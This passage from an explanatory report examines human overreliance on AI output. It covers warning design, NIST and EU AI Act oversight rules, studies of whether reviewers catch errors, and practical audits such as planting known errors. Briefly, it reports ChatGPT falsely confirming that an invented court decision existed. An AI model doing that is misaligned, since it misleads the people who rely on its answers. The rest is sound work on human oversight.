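(For highlighting, the figures for wrong answers are the share of people who chose the wrong vehicle on the third pair.)

The evidence is strongest for providing good sources, which reduced acceptance of wrong answers without reducing acceptance of right ones. Highlighting had a larger effect, but under unusually favorable conditions. First-person hedges come close to reducing acceptance of wrong answers alone, and how much harm they do depends on how often the model hedges right answers. Ordinary explanations don't have this selective effect, although they may still be worth including when the model is usually right.

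The longest of these experiments, on AI plans, took about an hour, so none of these results shows what happens after weeks of use. A 30-second delay might make a new user think, but someone who asks 50 questions a day would spend 25 minutes waiting and might look at their phone instead. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites research on "alert fatigue" among doctors, who may stop paying attention to warnings when they see too many. It also cites evidence that cognitive forcing can make automation bias worse.

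Warnings may lose their effect faster as models improve, because a larger share of them will be false alarms. Suppose a model makes 20 errors in 1,000 answers, and the software highlights 80% of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones. It will highlight 16 wrong answers and 49 right ones, so about three-quarters of the warnings will be false alarms. People who check several highlighted answers and find nothing wrong may reasonably stop checking.

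Showing fewer warnings might help. Chang Liu and colleagues propose intervening only when someone's behavior suggests overreliance, such as when they paste in a long answer without having read the task. Careful users would then see few warnings, and might still notice one when it appeared. Liu and colleagues have identified some behaviors such a system could look for, but haven't tested whether interrupting people at those moments helps them catch more errors.

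## What organisations and regulators require, and whether it works

Even when a chatbot links to its sources or highlights doubtful numbers, companies still have to decide who on their staff checks its answers and who is responsible when a mistake gets through. Governments make some of these decisions for them. Most of the resulting rules assume that a person who reviews an AI's output will catch its errors.

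### NIST's suggested actions

NIST's generative AI profile contains 212 suggested actions, each tagged with the risks it addresses. Of these, 58 are tagged Human-AI Configuration, which covers overreliance, and 57 Harmful Bias and Homogenization.

The totals are nearly equal, but most of the 57 actions concern bias, harmful content or consultation with affected groups, and only four deal directly with sameness. The table lists those four and the five actions most relevant to overreliance.

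| Risk | Action | What NIST suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Homogenization | GV-1.3-005 | Rank the risks of AI systems, possibly with special levels for model collapse and algorithmic monoculture |
| Homogenization | MS-2.10-003 | Check that training data contains no duplicates, especially if a model wrote it |
| Homogenization | MS-2.11-005 | Measure how much training data is model-written, and check that the data isn't too uniform |
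| Homogenization | MG-2.2-009 | Consider using model-written data that matches real-world statistics and doesn't add to homogenization |
| Overreliance | GV-3.2-003 | Define acceptable uses, including the kinds of request a system should refuse |
| Overreliance | MP-3.4-005 | Track the results that people and AI achieve together, and use them to make improvements |
| Overreliance | MS-2.8-004 | Test the instructions on users |
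| Overreliance | MS-3.3-002 | Study how people perceive AI content and how they might act on it |
| Overreliance | MG-3.2-008 | Have people review outputs where the model performs poorly |

Three of the four actions on sameness concern training data. None involves asking a model the same question many times and comparing the answers, so a company could follow all four without noticing that its model gives many bakers who ask for a slogan the same one.

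The actions on overreliance are more specific, but they have gaps too. None of the 212 actions mentions automation bias, and only two use the term "over-reliance", in connection with third-party data and quantitative metrics. This may be partly because the working group that advised NIST concentrated on governance, testing before release, tracing where content came from, and disclosing incidents.

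In action MS-4.2-004, NIST suggests recording when people override an AI's decisions. These records would help an organisation see how much its staff rely on the AI, but NIST tags the action only with Information Integrity and suggests using the records to look for problems with the origin of content.

None of these voluntary actions sets a limit on how many errors reviewers may miss, and NIST's tables give no evidence of how well any action works.

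### What EU law requires today

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets binding rules for human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess creditworthiness or control safety features in medical devices. Companies that supply these systems must make it possible for the people overseeing them to stay aware of "the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output" (as quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya) and to disregard or reverse that output.

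Organisations that use a high-risk AI system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page.

Neither duty applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on July 27, postponed both because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. It also weakened Article 4, on AI literacy.

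| Duty | Original start date | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI literacy (Article 4) | February 2, 2025 | Applies in a weaker form |
| Oversight of listed high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit (Articles 14 and 26) | August 2, 2026 | Starts December 2, 2027 |
| Oversight of high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices (Articles 14 and 26) | August 2, 2027 | Starts August 2, 2028 |

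Even then, the rules won't cover a system that was already on the market unless its design changes significantly. A hiring tool that first goes on sale in November 2027 could stay exempt for years, and its supplier could keep selling new copies of the same design. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on August 2, 2030.

The European Union used to require organisations to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Organisations now have to take measures that support the development of AI literacy, but they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. An employer therefore doesn't have to show that staff can spot a wrong answer. The EU made this change partly to reduce the burden on smaller companies.

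Much everyday use of chatbots falls outside the high-risk rules. For example, the Act lists AI that helps judges research the law as high-risk, but not a chatbot that a lawyer uses to write a brief.

*Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the rule on automation bias may also be hard to enforce. An inspector can check whether a manual warns about the bias, but can't easily check whether employees remember the warning while they work. The paper also finds that the Act, by focusing on suppliers, doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, an employer that assigns someone 400 cases a day leaves them little time to check each one, however good the supplier's manual is.

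### No general rule against sameness

The AI Act doesn't limit how alike a system's outputs can be. The closest provisions concern bias. The 2026 amendments mention outputs that influence later inputs, but only in the rules on when organisations may process sensitive personal data to find and correct bias. The amendments don't require anyone to look for bias.

Another rule requires companies that supply generative AI to mark its outputs as artificial in a form that software can detect. The deadline for systems already on the market was December 2, 2026. Reliable marks would help developers limit the share of model-written text in training data, which could slow the loss of rare content. They wouldn't make the outputs themselves more varied.

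Some laws address shared systems in particular industries. EU banks and insurers must assess the risk of depending too heavily on one technology supplier, and in 2025 New York restricted software that helps competing landlords set rents. The EU rule is mainly about outages and the New York law about prices. A bank could satisfy the EU rule by using two suppliers whose products run on the same model.

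### Do reviewers catch errors?

In a 2022 article, Ben Green examined 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded that people generally can't provide the oversight these policies require. The policies can make matters worse, because a reviewer's presence makes a faulty system look safe and lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for its errors.

Green also criticised laws that restrict only decisions made "solely" by a machine. An agency can avoid such a law by adding an employee who approves nearly everything. If something goes wrong, that employee may take the blame despite having little control over the system, a position the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone".

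Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, and to provide evidence that its planned form of oversight is effective, before it adopts the system. This is stricter than Article 14, which requires a supplier to make oversight possible but doesn't require anyone to report how many errors the overseers catch.

Green's evidence came mostly from older systems, such as programs that estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. Experiments with chatbots support Green's main point but not its strongest version. In many of these experiments, people accept most wrong advice but reject some, so a reviewer can still be useful. How useful a reviewer is depends on how many errors they catch and how many good outputs they spoil.

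Training has had mixed results. In an experiment published in 2000, Linda Skitka and colleagues taught some participants about automation bias before a simulated flight task. The training reduced errors of commission (following wrong advice) but not errors of omission (missing what the system failed to flag). This is encouraging for chatbots, where most overreliance involves errors of commission. But a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias, even among experts, and the doctors in the Pakistani trial accepted flawed advice despite a 20-hour course on AI.

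Adding a second reviewer may not help either. In the 2000 experiment, pairs made these errors as often as individuals did. For some uses of biometric identification, the AI Act requires two people to confirm a match separately, which is probably better than having them work together. But two people who see the same convincing output may still make the same mistake.

### Invented citations

Since 1983, US federal court rules have required lawyers to make a reasonable inquiry before signing a filing, which includes checking its citations. The requirement did not stop lawyers in a New York case from citing six court decisions that did not exist. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether one of the decisions was real and got a reply that it was. In June 2023, the judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

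That fine received worldwide publicity, but the problem grew. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about material that AI invented. By November 2025 it had more than 500 entries, many of them involving people without a lawyer.

Some judges have imposed harsher penalties. In July 2025, a federal judge in Alabama removed three lawyers from a case over invented citations and referred them to the state bar, reasoning that fines and embarrassment evidently weren't deterring people. The lawyers' firm had already warned its staff about the risks of AI, and the judge did not punish the firm.

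Checking ought to work well for legal citations, because anyone with a legal database can find out within minutes whether a cited case exists, and a lawyer who fails to do so risks public disgrace. If a duty to verify isn't enough under these conditions, it is unlikely to be enough for a business forecast or a medical summary, which take far longer to check.

However, the database can't show how often lawyers fail, because it includes only fabrications that someone caught, and no one knows how many filings written with AI contained only real cases. In court, the opposing lawyer also has a strong reason to look for mistakes, a safeguard that most workplaces lack.

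### Deciding which cases need a person

An organisation can start by deciding which cases to leave to the AI, which to give to a person, and when that person should see the AI's answer. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) develops a method for making these choices in yes-or-no decisions and tests it on people who judged whether statements were true.

The AI, GPT-4o, gave a probability that each statement was true. If these probabilities are well calibrated, the AI alone will be right 95% of the time on statements it gives a probability of 95% or 5%. The researchers also measured how often people were right after seeing each probability. The AI should decide alone wherever it is more accurate than a person who has seen its probability.

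For example, suppose people are right 88% of the time on statements that the AI rates 95% likely to be true. Leaving those statements to the AI avoids seven errors per 100. But if people are right 70% of the time on statements that the AI rates 55% likely, a person should decide those, since the AI alone would be right only 55% of the time.

Agarwal and colleagues found that people often did worse than the AI when it was confident, because they gave too much weight to their own knowledge. They then compared five designs in a second experiment:

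| Who decides | What people see |
|---|---|
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest | The AI's probability |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest | Nothing from the AI |
| People decide every case | The AI's probability |
| People decide every case | One of three signals, roughly "likely false", "uncertain" or "likely true" |
| People decide every case | Nothing from the AI |

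The first design was the most accurate, but its lead over the second was not statistically significant. People improved the results by deciding the cases that were hard for the AI, and seeing the AI's probability for those cases added almost nothing. When people had to decide every case, the AI's probability did help, and the three simple signals worked about as well as the exact figure. The method had predicted the accuracy of all five designs to within 1.6 percentage points.

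These results challenge any policy that sends every output to a human reviewer, because reviewers can overrule a confident AI that is right. But the participants were members of the public, and the experiment treated all errors as equally serious. A hospital may reasonably want a doctor to see even a confident result if a mistake could kill someone.

The best division of work between people and AI also changes with the model. For GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, Agarwal and colleagues estimated that the best design would still send a substantial share of statements to people, but would be only negligibly more accurate than using the AI alone. An organisation would therefore need to repeat the measurements when it changes models. It should also check the AI's probabilities against past cases with known answers, because the method fails if those probabilities are badly calibrated.

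### Testing reviewers with known errors

For the cases that people do review, an organisation can measure how many errors they catch by planting some. Airport security services already do something similar when they add images of fictional weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags. The procedure has four steps:

1. Take outputs that experts have confirmed are right, and insert errors like those the model has made before.
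2. Mix them into the reviewers' normal work without marking them.
3. Count the planted errors that reviewers catch and the correct outputs that they wrongly reject.
4. Remove every planted error before anyone can act on it.

Suppose reviewers catch 12 of 20 planted errors (60%), and 3% of the model's real outputs are wrong. Of every 1,000 outputs, 30 will contain an error. If real errors are as easy to spot as planted ones, reviewers will catch 18 of them and miss 12.

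Twenty planted errors give only a rough estimate. The 95% confidence interval for the catch rate is about 39% to 78%, so the number of missed errors could be from 7 to 18. If reviewers caught 120 of 200 planted errors instead, that range would narrow to 10–14.

The assumption that planted errors are as hard to catch as real ones matters as much as the sample size. If real errors are subtler and reviewers catch only 30% of them, 21 of the 30 will get through. Adding 20 planted errors to a batch of 1,000 outputs also raises the error rate from 3% to about 5%, which may make reviewers more alert. That would be a benefit, but the catch rate might fall below the measured rate once the planting stopped.

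Whether a review helps can depend on how many correct outputs the reviewers wrongly reject. In the example, the reviewers also see 970 correct outputs. If they wrongly change 2% of these, they spoil about 19 outputs while correcting 18. Unless the errors they catch are more serious than the ones they introduce, the review costs money and has no overall benefit.

### Checking a random sample

To measure how often outputs are wrong, an organisation needs specialists to check a random sample from scratch, without seeing the reviewers' verdicts. The sample should include cases the AI decided alone, since nobody else will look at them. These checks can also reveal kinds of error that nobody thought to plant when testing the reviewers.

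The sample has to be fairly large. If 12 errors per 1,000 outputs get past the reviewers, a sample of 200 reviewed outputs has about a 9% chance of containing no errors. A manager could easily conclude from that result that the reviewers were catching everything.

The same sample can help detect homogenization, because a specialist who reads 50 product descriptions together will notice if half begin the same way. The organisation can then measure how varied the descriptions are and repeat the check after it changes the model or the prompt.

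### Practice without AI, and more than one model

An organisation can also have staff handle some cases without AI. This keeps them in practice and shows how well they do alone, which the organisation needs to know to judge whether the AI is helping. It should choose these cases at random, because staff might choose the easy ones. If the AI makes the work more accurate, staff will make more errors without it, so these cases should be ones where a mistake does little harm or where someone can check the result afterwards. Evidence that AI erodes existing skills is mixed, so learning how well staff do alone may be a more certain benefit than keeping them in practice.

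Finally, an organisation can avoid using one model for every decision. If an employer uses the same model to screen job applicants, check the screening and answer complaints about it, a single flaw could affect all three steps. Using a different model to check the screening may help, but models share many errors, so a person who judges the application before seeing the AI's result is a more independent check.

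AI products from different suppliers may use the same underlying model. NIST suggests keeping an inventory of AI systems that includes the model underlying each one (action GV-1.6-003), which would show where products share a model.

An employer's own inventory can't show whether competitors use the same model. Bommasani and colleagues could study a shared hiring system only because all the employers in their data used one vendor. Neither the AI Act nor NIST's suggested actions call for anyone to collect such data across employers.
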